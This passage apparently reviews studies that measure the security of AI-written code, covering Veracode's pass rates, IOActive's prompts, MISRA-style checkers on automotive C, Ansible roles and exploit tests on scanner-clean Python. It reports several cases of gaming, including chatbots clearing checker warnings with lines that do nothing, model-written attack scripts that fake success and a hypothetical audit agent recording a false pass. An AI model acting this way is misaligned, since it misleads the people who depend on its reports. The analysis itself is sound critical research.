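Counting every parameter equally also hides the serious failures. The team rated the risk of missing each parameter by multiplying likelihood by impact. No header parameter was rated above "Medium", but four other parameters were rated "Extreme": three cookie flags and protection against session fixation, an attack in which the victim logs in under a session identifier that the attacker already knows. Claude's application scored 13 points and DeepSeek's scored 11, but Claude's missed all four "Extreme" parameters while DeepSeek's missed three.

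### Veracode's pass rate

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) found that 45% of AI-written samples failed a security test, a widely quoted figure. Veracode sells code scanning and used its own scanner to check the samples.

Each task in the test is a single function with a gap in it. A comment describes what the missing code should do, and the model can do it securely or insecurely. One task asks for a user's record from a database, for example. The model can paste the user's ID into the text of the query, which allows SQL injection, or pass it separately as a parameter. Veracode built the tasks around four weaknesses:

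- SQL injection
- cross-site scripting (XSS), where a page treats an attacker's text as live code
- log injection, where an attacker's input forges entries in a log
- broken or risky cryptographic algorithms

There are 80 tasks, five for each of four weaknesses in each of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). The scanner checks each completed function for the weakness its task targets, and the pass rate is the share of functions without it. Code that doesn't compile isn't scanned. Veracode didn't test whether the code works as intended, so a function could pass by leaving out the query, but this was extremely rare in a small subset checked manually.

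In 2025, more than 100 models passed an average of 55% of the security tasks, and the quoted 45% figure is their average failure rate. Every task gave the model a chance to make one of four chosen mistakes, so the figure doesn't mean that 45% of all AI-written code is insecure.

A benchmark's overall pass rate depends heavily on which mistakes it tests for. In October 2026 the pass rates were 87.4% for cryptography, 83.7% for SQL injection, 18% for XSS and 12.6% for log injection. A benchmark with only the first two would have reported about 86%, and one with only the last two about 15%. Veracode's overall figure falls in between because its tasks are split evenly between things that models do well and things they do badly.

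Some of the failures on XSS and log injection may also be weak evidence about the model. To avoid them, the model has to clean any text from a user, and Veracode concedes that the model may not be able to tell which variables contain such text. A complete application might clean the text before it reaches the function. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, gives an example from a website built with Claude Code. Its sign-up form rejects addresses that contain line breaks, and the code behind it never logs the address, so nobody can forge a log entry that way. Vonk could establish this only by tracing the address through the code.

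Scores barely changed with newer models until Veracode's October 2025 update, when OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini reached 72% and GPT-5 reached 70%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The non-reasoning GPT-5-chat scored 52%, and recent models from other companies scored between 49% and 59%. Veracode suggests that reasoning acts as a kind of internal code review and that OpenAI trained the newer models on security tasks. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o4 Mini scored 59%, the same as the non-reasoning GPT-4.1. Reasoning models still scored higher in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026), at 56% against 51% for non-reasoning models.

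The newest edition came out on 29 October 2026. Veracode (2026) reports an average of 62%, up from 56% in July, and calls this the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol share first place at 73%, one point above the previous record of 72%, which GPT-5 Mini scored a year earlier. Veracode says the new record breaks "the previous high of 68%", but its *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) also gives 72% as the previous year's best.

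The six-point rise in the average is also less reliable than it looks. Vonk points out that some of it may come from stronger models joining the list, since Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. Vonk also noticed that the pass rates average only 50.4% across the four weaknesses and 52.9% across the four languages, and found no explanation for the gap between these figures and 62%.

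July's figures have the same problem. Large, medium and small models averaged 53%, 51% and 51%, which can't combine to give the headline average of 56%. The breakdowns may include older models that the headline average leaves out. If so, the breakdowns understate recent progress, and Vonk's conclusion that log injection hasn't improved would be less certain.

### IOActive's 730 prompts

IOActive, a security consultancy, tested a much wider range of code. Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, gave 27 AI systems 730 prompts in 27 programming languages, none of which mentioned security. The prompts cover more than 200 categories of vulnerability, including many in mobile apps and cloud configuration. A set of 72 automated detectors read the code and awarded two points for adequate security controls, one for incomplete controls and none for an exploitable flaw with no meaningful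 mitigation:

**score = points awarded ÷ (730 × 2) × 100%**

A system that got one point on every prompt would score 50% without producing any fully secure code. In Veracode's test, each function either passes or fails.

Flood gives the average score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places. The individual scores in the ranking average 59.8%, so that figure is probably correct.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored higher inside a coding application than when used directly. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% through OpenAI's API, 78.7% in OpenAI's Codex app and 83.8% in Codex with a set of security instructions switched on. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.9% when used directly and 63.4% in Claude Code. The 23 models that Flood tested directly scored between 54.1% and 62.8%, so moving GPT-5.4 into Codex made more than twice as much difference as switching from the worst of those models to the best. Veracode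 tests only models used directly, so its leaderboard may not be a reliable guide for developers who work in coding applications.

StarCoder2, a small open model with 15 billion parameters, scored highest of those 23 models, ahead of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This result is hard to take at face value. The score doesn't depend on whether the code works, so StarCoder2 may have come first because a weaker model writes simpler or less complete programs, which give the detectors less to flag.

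Flood also had 20 models answer the same prompts five times. Each model's overall score was fairly stable, but on 13.8% of individual tests a model got full marks in one run and zero in another. For example, a model might disable a dangerous XML parser feature in one run and leave it on in the next. A single program is therefore weak evidence about a model. GPT-5.2 averaged 77% in these repeat runs but only 60.7% in the main ranking, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The repeat runs may have used a different measure or a smaller set of prompts.

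### Different verdicts on the same weakness

Veracode and IOActive report similar averages, 62% and 59.8%, but their results for individual weaknesses can differ widely. In Veracode's October test, 87.4% of the cryptography samples passed, whereas Flood found 70.2% of 756 cryptography samples vulnerable. Both used static analysis on code from prompts that didn't mention security. Veracode's tasks test only whether the model chose a broken algorithm. Flood's category probably also includes sound algorithms used badly, although differences between the detectors could explain part of the gap.

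Results for XSS differ in the other direction. In the study by Dora and colleagues, three of the five applications passed both checks for injected scripts and HTML. In the same year, Veracode's *We Asked 100+ AI Models to Write Code* (2025) reported that 86% of the relevant samples failed. Five applications is a very small sample, and the prompts also differed. Dora's team asked for secure login pages, while Veracode asked for one missing part of a function without mentioning security.

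The choice of scanner can determine whether a weakness is detected. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) used seven tools, all now old, to write Python for 81 prompts targeting 12 weaknesses. They first scanned the code with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which found no instances of six of the weaknesses, including SQL injection. More than half of the prompts (45 of 81) targeted those six. CodeQL had no suitable query for three of them, so the lack of findings for those three is not evidence that the code was free of them.

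The results from the first method alone could be read as good news for more than half of the experiment. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to look for the six weaknesses, and from both methods together they concluded that the vast majority of snippets contained a flaw of high or critical severity. That conclusion relies on GPT-4o's judgments, and GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools under test.

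All of these studies graded code mainly or entirely as text, except Dora's, which doesn't explain how the team reached its answers. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) reports that static and dynamic scanners dominate in practice. A tester with a complete backend can use a dynamic scanner, which sends requests to the running program through its exposed addresses. The scanner would detect the headers the site actually sends, including any the web server adds, which would settle the doubt about a quarter of Dora's checklist.

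Static and dynamic scanners are unlikely to have information about which customer owns which order, so a person has to test access by logging in as one customer and requesting another customer's order. A static scanner could therefore find no problems in a backend, and a dynamic scanner only a few missing headers, even though a person could retrieve every order by changing a number in the URL. A report that gives only one of these results would be accurate but badly misleading.

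### Why a Top 10 score isn't ASVS conformance

Veracode fairly describes its failing samples as containing OWASP Top 10 vulnerabilities, but its test covers only a small part of the list. None of the four weaknesses it tests for belongs to broken access control, the first category in the 2021 list. A model could score 100% on the test and still write the open document download that Vanta found in two upload handlers.

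The gap exists because Veracode needed weaknesses that a model could avoid using the task description alone. It left out path manipulation because the model would have to know which file paths are legitimate in that application. Access control has the same difficulty, since a single function rarely shows who should be able to see what.

Other researchers find flaws first and then sort them into Top 10 categories. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) does this with 17 classes of vulnerability, which fall under headings such as injection, broken access control and security misconfiguration. The labels help a security team find the right guidance, but they don't show that anyone tested the rest of each category or the categories with no findings. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (2026) uses language models to grade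 applications on OWASP's input validation practices and explicitly leaves the other areas for later, so an application with no working login could still earn a high "trustworthiness" score.

An application conforms to ASVS only if it meets every applicable requirement at the claimed level, and Veracode's four weaknesses correspond to a few of those requirements. Dora's checklist covers login, cookies and headers much more thoroughly, but its 48 parameters don't include a check for whether a logged-in customer can open somebody else's account. An application could therefore satisfy all 48 and still fail every requirement in the ASVS chapter on authorization.

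These percentages aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Grok's 42% is the share of controls on Dora's list that one application met. Veracode's 62% is the average share of functions that avoided one particular mistake. Codex's 83.8% is the share of available points it earned, with half credit for incomplete controls. An application that meets 42% of Dora's controls could still avoid every mistake in Veracode's test, because most of the controls it lacks might be MFA and headers.

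Comparisons within one test are safer if the tasks, the checker and the treatment of "not applicable" items stay the same. A comparison over time also needs the same models at both dates, or at least separate figures for the models tested both times.

### An audit with a replayable record

Vanta, Veracode and IOActive all published scores that don't add up. A complete record of every check would let readers find out what happened.

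dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA-Security*, proposes a system that keeps such a record while AI agents audit a code repository. The audit has 26 tasks, which contain 95 checks in 16 areas such as authentication, authorization, file uploads and cryptography. First, agents work out what the software consists of and where an attacker could reach it. They then audit one area per task, combine the findings into a list of vulnerabilities ranked by severity, and write a report with a security score from 0 to 100.

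The agents can't edit the audit's results directly. An agent has to claim a task before working on it, then submit its findings in a fixed format. Each finding should name the check and give its result, the severity, the code or configuration that serves as evidence, an explanation and a suggested fix. A conventional program called the orchestrator rejects submissions that break the rules, such as work on a task that another agent has claimed or a finding in the wrong format. It adds accepted submissions to an append-only log, and nobody can quietly reopen a finished task.

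Anyone with the log can replay it. A program applies the recorded events in order, rebuilds the state of the audit and compares a hash of the result, a short fingerprint of the data, with the stored one. If the hashes match, the reader knows that the results follow from the accepted events and can trace a line in the final report back to a particular check. The reader can also see whether the agents submitted a result for every check. This improves on asking a chatbot to "review this repository", where the scope may be unclear and a second attempt may give a different answer.

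However, a replay doesn't run the model again or look at the code. Suppose an agent audits the letting agency's upload service from the first section. It finds that users must log in, wrongly infers that the login code also checks who owns each document, and records a pass with the relevant lines as evidence. The submission has the right format, so the orchestrator accepts it. Every replay will reproduce the false pass with a matching hash, while any tenant can still download another tenant's passport. The record proves what the agent reported. The orchestrator can't detect the mistake, but a human reviewer could by reading the cited lines.

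dos Santos Filho is clear about these limits. The system doesn't prove that vulnerabilities are absent, doesn't replace penetration testing (attacks by a hired tester) and isn't a certification. Weak instructions for the checks would produce an audit that is well documented but poor.

The paper's 95 checks are also only loosely tied to ASVS. The paper cites ASVS and the Top 10 as references for the areas it covers, and lists compliance mapping as future work. Even if each check matched a different ASVS requirement, together they would cover only 28% of the 345 requirements.

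The paper describes how the system's author plans to evaluate it but reports no results. The plan calls for at least two repositories, one small enough for a person to inspect all of the audit's output, and for comparisons with a plain chatbot review and with the same checklist used without the log. The evaluation would measure whether the agents follow the protocol, whether the replay works, whether the checks and documents are complete, and whether the report is useful. None of these measures counts the vulnerabilities that the agents miss. An evaluator could measure those misses by planting known flaws in a repository and counting how many the audit marks as passes.

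## Rule checkers on automotive C and Ansible code

Researchers can plant known flaws in code to find out what a checker misses. They can also run the checker on working code by experienced engineers to see what it penalises without good reason. Two studies from 2026 used this second method to compare generated code with human code, one for car software and the other for scripts that configure servers.

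### What MISRA asks for

MISRA is a collaboration of vehicle manufacturers, suppliers, consultancies and academics. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, its C guidelines began when Ford and Land Rover found they were each writing coding rules for car software. The first edition appeared in 1998 and the current one in 2025. AUTOSAR, another industry partnership, defines a layered architecture for car software and has its own C++ rules.

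MISRA's (2020) guidance on claiming compliance divides its guidelines into rules, which depend only on the source code, and directives, which also depend on things like documents or functional requirements. Tools can't fully check even the rules. For example, code in another file can determine whether a variable has a value when the program reads it. MISRA concludes that no tool will ever find every violation without raising false alarms. It considers the ability to examine the whole program, not just one file at a time, essential in a tool.

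A project can comply with MISRA while breaking some of its guidelines, so a raw count of violations doesn't show whether the project complies. Developers may never break a mandatory guideline, but they may break a required one if a technical authority approves a written justification, called a deviation. They may break advisory guidelines without a deviation.

MISRA's guidelines also mix safety rules, which are meant to prevent accidental failures, with security rules, which are meant to prevent attacks. Some rules do both. For example, checking the length of a message before copying it prevents a crash if the message is corrupted and stops an attacker from overwriting memory with a message that is deliberately too long. Other rules, such as requiring braces around the body of an `if` statement, have little to do with attacks. MISRA added security guidelines in 2019, but coding rules still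 don't cover who has access to what. A good MISRA result is therefore some evidence against memory and arithmetic errors, but very little evidence that an attacker can't take over the car.

### Violations in AUMOVIO's code

In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested a coding assistant on production code from AUMOVIO, a car supplier. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, so they were evaluating their own tool. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the code and the rules are proprietary.

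The team wrote its own rules, inspired by MISRA and AUTOSAR. The 57 coding rules for C and 107 for C++ cover practices such as checking pointers, buffer limits and error codes. Another 37 rules for C and 30 for C++ cover architecture, such as keeping modules separate. AUMOVIO's engineers chose patterns they considered important, and the team turned them into regular expressions (text search patterns). Vanta's pattern scorer uses the same basic method. The team left out any rule that requires following data through the program or from one function to another, so the rules cover only a simplified part of AUMOVIO's normal checks.

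The team held back 822 of more than 6,000 functions for testing, 574 in C and 248 in C++. For each function, the models received the signature, documentation and requirements and wrote the body. The team then counted violations in the generated functions and in the versions that AUMOVIO's engineers had written before the assistant existed. The table shows the average number of violations per function.

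| Author of the code | C coding | C architecture | C++ coding | C++ architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, rules in the prompt | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
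| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The engineers did worse than every model on C, with twice as many coding violations and four times as many architecture violations as the best model. They did best on C++ coding rules. All of the models are old by now, but the checkers' results for the engineers' code are more interesting.

### A null check that isn't needed

Zinovyeva and colleagues inspected the output and don't believe that the models wrote better C. The invented example below shows the problem. A pointer holds the address of some data, and a null pointer holds no valid address, so a program that tries to read through one may crash. Here an engineer checks the pointer once, in the function that receives it:

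```c
void UpdateGauge(const EngineData_t *engine)
{
    if (engine != NULL)
    {
        DrawNeedle(ReadRpm(engine));
    }
}
```

`UpdateGauge` is the only function that calls `ReadRpm`, so the engineer keeps `ReadRpm` short:

```c
static uint16_t ReadRpm(const EngineData_t *engine)
{
    return engine->rpm;
}
```

A model that sees only the description of `ReadRpm` might write this instead:

```c
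static uint16_t ReadRpm(const EngineData_t *engine)
{
    uint16_t rpm = 0U;
    if (engine != NULL)
    {
        rpm = engine->rpm;
    }
    return rpm;
}
```

A checker that looks for a null check inside each function reports a violation in the engineer's version but not in the model's. But the two programs behave identically, because `ReadRpm` never receives a null pointer.

The extra check can help if somebody later calls `ReadRpm` from a new place and forgets to check the pointer. The engineer's version may then crash, while the model's version will report an engine speed of zero. That could be worse than a crash if other code takes zero to mean that the engine has stopped. Extra branches also take up memory and make it harder to calculate how long the code takes to run, both of which matter in a car's small computers.

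The check might even break a real MISRA guideline, in which case adding it would raise the model's score on the imitation of MISRA while violating the actual standard. MISRA warns that its guidelines against conditions that never change and code that can never run can make some defensive coding impossible. In this program, `engine != NULL` is always true inside `ReadRpm`.

The checkers also reward functions with only one exit. This was a MISRA C rule, but the 2025 edition no longer requires compliance with it, according to Qt, a software tools company. Qt adds that the car safety standard ISO 26262 still encourages something similar. A checker based on older rules can therefore penalise code that the current MISRA C edition allows.

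The results from the fine-tuned models support the idea that the checkers mostly measure style. Fine-tuning here means further training on functions by AUMOVIO's engineers. Compared with Qwen3 with the rules in its prompt, the version trained without near-duplicates did worse on C and better on C++, moving towards the engineers' scores in all four columns and past them in the last. It may have learned the engineers' habits, including leaving out checks that the caller has already made. However, the researchers ran no significance tests, and the differences in C++ architecture are tiny.

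The C++ results are harder to explain. The researchers suggest that their C++ rules depend more on AUMOVIO's conventions, which its engineers follow routinely. That is plausible, but such conventions should matter most for the architecture rules, and the engineers clearly lead only on the coding rules. Outsiders can't investigate this without seeing the rules.

Nobody compiled or ran the generated functions, so a function could score well and do the wrong thing. The paper prints an example from the training data that checks an engine's speed and temperature. It starts with the null check that the checkers reward. If the speed is out of range, the function returns before checking the temperature, so an engine that is both running too fast and overheating gets only the speed error. The diagram supplied with the function specifies this order, so it may be intentional, but a regular expression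 couldn't determine whether it is.

### Nine developers try the assistant

Nine AUMOVIO developers volunteered to use the assistant on their own work for two weeks and then answered a survey. The assistant has separate tools to generate code, edit it and verify it against the rules. The researchers gave developers direct access to the verification tool because they think the model that wrote the code cannot reliably determine whether that code needs checking.

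According to the paper's abstract, developers reported verification as the most-used tool, but it led by only one vote, with four of the ten votes against three each for the other two tools. Four of the nine developers used the assistant daily and four rarely. Six of the eight who answered preferred the models that had the rules in the prompt to the fine-tuned ones, but speed may explain this. The hosted models available to them with the rules in the prompt took about 15 to 29 seconds to respond, while the fine-tuned ones took 85 to 94.

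When asked how often the output followed the rules, one developer said always, five said most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. They seem to have trusted the code less than one would expect from its scores. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone used the generated code in a product.

Developers also ran the verification tool on their own code, which could be useful because people forget checks too. But if they add a null check wherever the tool flags a missing one, their code will gain the same redundant branches as the generated code. The pilot didn't measure whether this happened.

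### Five chatbots and MISRA C++ in 2025

An earlier experiment used a commercial MISRA checker, and its counts are also hard to interpret. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots for a C++ program that calculates checksums, which are short values that reveal whether data has changed in transit. The prompt demanded 100% MISRA compliance. The tool PC-lint Plus then found violations in all five programs:

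| Chatbot | Violations |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 13 |
| ChatGPT | 18 |
| Copilot | 25 |
| Gemini | 32 |
| Meta AI | 67 |

The prompt asked for compliance and the chatbots still failed, yet Zinovyeva and colleagues cite the failure as evidence that models don't produce compliant code "by default".

DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations, but it didn't compile, and its lead over ChatGPT comes entirely from test code. Sixteen of ChatGPT's 18 violations are on two lines that only test the checksums. One of those lines lists eight bytes of sample data and accounts for 12 violations. Without the test code, ChatGPT has two violations (one of an advisory rule) and DeepSeek has eight.

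The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It covers one small program from each of five old chatbots. Umer also used the 2008 edition of the C++ rules, which MISRA replaced in 2023.

### Security smells in Ansible code

Ansible is a tool that configures servers automatically. Developers describe the setup they want in text files, and a reusable set of these files is called a role. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for a role that installs Tomcat, a server for Java web applications. The prompt didn't mention security. They compared the results with 119 Tomcat roles people had published on Ansible Galaxy, a public library.

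The researchers found security smells in all 16 generated roles. These are signs in the code that the resulting server may be insecure. None of the roles used Ansible Vault, which encrypts passwords and keys, and the paper reports passwords or other sensitive data written directly into the code. Fifteen had no error handling, and six didn't set file permissions. The paper doesn't give these counts for the human roles.

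The comparison with people uses a security score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Only one model, Perplexity's Sonar, beat the average of all 135 roles. But the gap is small, with averages of about 0.60 for the models and 0.64 for the human-written roles, calculated from the published figures.

The score also comes from counting patterns, as *A Framework for Measuring the Quality of Infrastructure-as-Code Scripts* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes. A program counts 11 features, such as uses of Vault, firewall settings and file permissions, and divides each count by the length of the code. It then scales each result to between 0 and 1 and averages them. Four of the features are bad signs, such as outdated modules, so a role without them gets full marks on those four. If all features have equal weight, a role with none of the 11 scores 4 ÷ 11, or 0.36, without doing anything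 for security. The 2026 study may have used different weights.

Konala and colleagues also asked each model which standards or best practices its code followed, if any. Seven models named relevant ones, such as Ansible's own best practices, six claimed none, and three gave answers that the researchers judged inappropriate. OpenAI's o3, for example, named a Python style guide, although Ansible roles aren't written in Python, and Amazon's Nova Pro answered "Confidential". Code from the models that named relevant standards averaged 0.599 for security, compared with 0.618 for those that claimed none and 0.586 for those that gave inappropriate answers.

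The safer conclusion is that a model's claim to follow a standard is not a useful indicator of how secure its code is, not that naming a standard makes code less secure. Each model wrote only one role, and two unusual results explain the gap between the first two groups. Both groups average about 0.61 if we exclude Sonar, the best of the models that claimed no standard, and Pixtral Large, the worst of those that named a relevant one.

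### Putting the requirements in the prompt

Konala and colleagues then gave the same models a detailed list of requirements. Some were from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes recommended settings for common software. These were its 21 basic controls for Tomcat and 7 for MongoDB, a database. For example, one control was to restrict access to the log folder, with the exact permissions specified. The researchers also listed Ansible best practices in the prompt and told the models to check their work before finishing.

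The researchers count four of the 16 models as successful. They installed the resulting software on test servers and ran CIS-CAT Pro, the official tool for checking these controls:

| Source of the role | Tomcat controls met | MongoDB controls met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 85.7% |
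| Best human role | 23.8% | 42.85% |

The paper describes the output of all four models as compliant, which is generous given that Gemini's Tomcat server met 8 of the 21 controls. Pixtral's 47.1% can't be a score out of 21, though it would match 8 out of 17 if the tool skipped four controls. Only the two Claude models did well on both tasks.

The comparison with people is unfair because the models had the list of controls and the human authors weren't necessarily trying to meet them. Of the 119 human-written Tomcat roles, 113 didn't include the configuration templates that the controls require. Somebody who downloads a public role may also expect to add their own security settings. The results show that a detailed list can help a capable model a great deal, but they don't show that the model is better than an engineer with the same list.

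The other 12 models produced code that was incomplete, had syntax errors or didn't meet the requirements. The researchers say these models failed because they couldn't follow many instructions at once. That could be right, but each model had only one attempt at each task. The models are also old, so a success rate of 4 in 16 isn't a good guide to how current ones would perform.

Vargas and colleagues argue that putting requirements in the prompt works better than finding and fixing problems afterwards, but they didn't test the second approach on the same tasks. They mention an earlier benchmark in which only 8.4% of infrastructure code met security requirements after several rounds of feedback. That benchmark used different tasks and checks, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

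### Satisfying the pattern but not the standard

In both studies, the prompts contained the patterns the researchers later used for scoring. AUMOVIO's models received the full rule sets, with examples of good and bad code. The Ansible prompt included instructions to write a README file, add debugging tasks and avoid passwords, and the quality framework counts all three. The paper reports that quality scores rose by 19% to 49% with the new prompt, but some of that rise only shows that the models followed the prompt. The CIS-CAT results are better evidence because that tool inspected the installed software, so mentioning a setting wasn't enough to pass.

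Choosing a role by its overall quality score can mean choosing one that meets far fewer CIS controls. Among the 135 Tomcat roles, Gemini's ranked fifth for overall quality and Claude Sonnet 3.7's ranked eighth, but Gemini's met 8 of the controls and Claude's met 18.

Umer's experiment includes two smaller examples of the same problem. The checker flagged Copilot's program for calculating checksums and never using them. Copilot added the line `(void)xorChecksum;`, which counts as a use but does nothing. Meta AI cleared a similar warning by making the program return one of its checksums when it finished. Operating systems normally treat any nonzero return value as a failure, so a correct checksum would usually look like a failure. Both changes removed the warning without giving the checksum a purpose. This hardly matters in test code, where both changes were made, but in a real brake controller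 the same change could hide that the data is never checked.

Code can therefore match a checker's pattern without meeting the standard that the pattern stands in for, and code that does its job can fail the check. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes a car software module for which a tool proved every property the researchers had specified. A MISRA checker still found six violations of required rules in it, four of them missing braces. Those are real violations, and braces help prevent mistakes when somebody edits the code later, but their absence doesn't change how the module behaves today.

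A much larger comparison suggests that the mismatch between a checker's warnings and how programs behave when run isn't limited to homemade checkers. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) collected 8,918 C++ solutions to programming contest problems, written by people and by three older open models. The static analyser clang-tidy flagged 59.2% of the human programs and only 28% to 34% of the models' programs. When the researchers ran the programs with sanitizers, which detect memory and arithmetic errors as they happen, they found errors in 9.3% of the models' programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones.

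The warnings pointed in the wrong direction, but the study used contest problems, which are very different from car software. Warnings from cppcheck, another static analyser in the study, mostly depended on the length of the code. Length matters for AUMOVIO's figures too, because they are counts per function and don't adjust for it.

Ordinary tests would have caught most of the models' errors. Of the 614 model-written programs that the sanitizers flagged, 600 also failed at least one correctness test, compared with only 16 of the 43 flagged human programs. If generated car software is similar, compiling AUMOVIO's 822 functions and running tests on them would reveal more about their safety than checking them with better regular expressions.

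## Code that passes scanners and fails under attack

Mahmud and colleagues compared scanner warnings with memory and arithmetic errors, but an attacker can't exploit every such error. A more direct test is to attack programs that a scanner has passed, as Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) did in *Beyond Static Guarantees*. They found evidence of an exploitable flaw in 95 of 654 Python files with clean scans (14.53%).

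### From 1,355 files to 95

The researchers ran two widely used scanners on 1,355 Python files from three public security datasets. Bandit looks for insecure constructions specific to Python, and Semgrep matches code against a large library of rules. The researchers removed every file that drew even a minor warning from either tool. The scanners flagged 701 files and passed 654.

GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, then checked the 654 clean files for possible weaknesses. It had to look up the official CWE definition of each weakness before reporting it. The researchers ran the model on each file five times and kept only the weaknesses it reported at least three times. This left 394 suspected flaws in 235 files.

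In the third stage, the same model tried to exploit each suspected flaw. It looked up real examples of the weakness, wrote an attack script and ran it in an isolated container with no network access. The criterion for success depended on the weakness. For path traversal, for example, the script had to reach a file outside the permitted folder. The model again made five attempts, and the researchers counted a flaw as confirmed only if at least three succeeded.

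| Outcome | Suspected flaws | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 120 | 30.5% |
| Partly confirmed | 20 | 5.1% |
| Not triggered | 208 | 52.8% |
| Inconclusive | 46 | 11.7% |

The confirmed flaws were in 83 files, or 12.69% of those with clean scans. The headline figure of 14.53% also includes 12 files where flaws were only partially confirmed, meaning the program behaved as it would if it had the weakness, but the attack didn't fully succeed.

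Neither scanner reported any of the following weaknesses in any of the 1,355 files:

| Weakness | Confirmed cases |
| --- | --- |
| CWE-338: random numbers from a generator unsuited to security | 15 |
| CWE-916: a password hash that is too quick to compute | 9 |
| CWE-73: user input that controls a file name or path | 6 |
| CWE-770: no limit on the resources a program allocates | 6 |
| CWE-862: missing authorization | 6 |

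In the first section, the fast password hashing falls under CWE-916 and the letting agency's open download falls under CWE-862. The result for CWE-338 may partly reflect labelling, since in other files Bandit reported CWE-330, a broader weakness that includes CWE-338. Bandit still passed the 15 files in the table.

Running both scanners on the whole collection took 77 seconds. Each exploit attempt took an average of 33 seconds and used 36,388 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Checking one suspected flaw took five attempts, which added up to just under three minutes and about 182,000 tokens. Pourleyli and colleagues therefore recommend using exploit tests selectively, after methods that need less time and computation have narrowed the search.

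### What the 14.53% measures

The figure depends mostly on one dataset, *RedCode*, which supplied 810 of the files and 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built it to test whether coding agents would run dangerous code. They wrote a script for each of 25 risky scenarios and had language models produce variations, for example by renaming variables. They kept 30 scripts per scenario, all of which produced the unsafe result when run. Some resemble ordinary mistakes, such as generating a key from a predictable number. Others do harm without an attacker, for example by deleting the system's password file.

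The 83 files with confirmed flaws are therefore not 83 independent pieces of evidence. Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed 29 flaws involving weak random numbers and 27 involving uncontrolled resource use. Each total is close to the 30 scripts in one RedCode scenario, and RedCode has one scenario on predictable keys and another on flooding a network with data. The researchers don't say which dataset these flaws came from, but if most came from those two scenarios, nearly half of the confirmed flaws could derive from two original scripts.

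The other datasets aren't samples of everyday work either. CyberNative contains code that a model wrote to be vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 12 of its 42 suspected flaws. SecurityEval is the closest to ordinary programming, although its tasks also target known weaknesses, and the researchers confirmed only 2 of its 37 suspected flaws. None of the files came from a coding assistant working on a real project, so 14.53% isn't an estimate of how often generated code that passes scanners is exploitable.

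Some of the confirmations may also be wrong, because the same small model both suspected the flaws and confirmed them. It confirmed all 29 of the random-number flaws it suspected. Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge that the "attack" in these cases often only shows that the generator isn't cryptographic. That would confirm a flaw in a program that shuffles a playlist as well as in one that creates session tokens, though only the second needs a cryptographic generator. Repeating the attempt five times doesn't help if the model has the same misconception each time, and no person checked the verdicts.

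A model can also write an attack script that doesn't test the program. For example, the script might replace the function it was supposed to attack, or perform the dangerous operation itself and report success. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, developed a tool that screens such scripts, and it rejected 11.4% of them. The Toronto researchers also count 1,304 container runs, fewer than the 1,970 attempts needed for five rounds on 394 flaws. Either the count covers only some of the rounds, or the model sometimes reached a verdict without running anything.

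The figure may also be too low for these particular files. The model identified no possible flaws in 419 of the clean files, so it never attacked them. Some of the 208 flaws it failed to trigger might be exploitable on a machine with network access, or by a better attacker. Since most of the collection was unsafe by design, many more than 95 of the 654 clean files probably contain unsafe code.

Pourleyli and colleagues call their result a "lower bound" for the files they tested and an "upper-leaning estimate" for realistic code. Even the lower bound holds only if the confirmations are right.

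### How broken code earns a clean scan

A program can also scan clean because it doesn't work. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, three methods that aim to make models write secure code. All three ran on models that are now very old, such as GPT-3.5, so the results are of little use for judging current models. They are more useful as a test of the scanners, CodeQL and Bandit.

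The researchers used a benchmark whose tests check both whether a program works and whether it avoids a particular vulnerability. They also asked GPT-4o to judge the code. The percentages below are out of all the programs they requested, including some that SVEN and SafeCoder never produced.

| Verdict | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL finds nothing | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
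| Bandit finds nothing | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o judges it secure | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Tests show that it works and is secure | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Tests show that it doesn't work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

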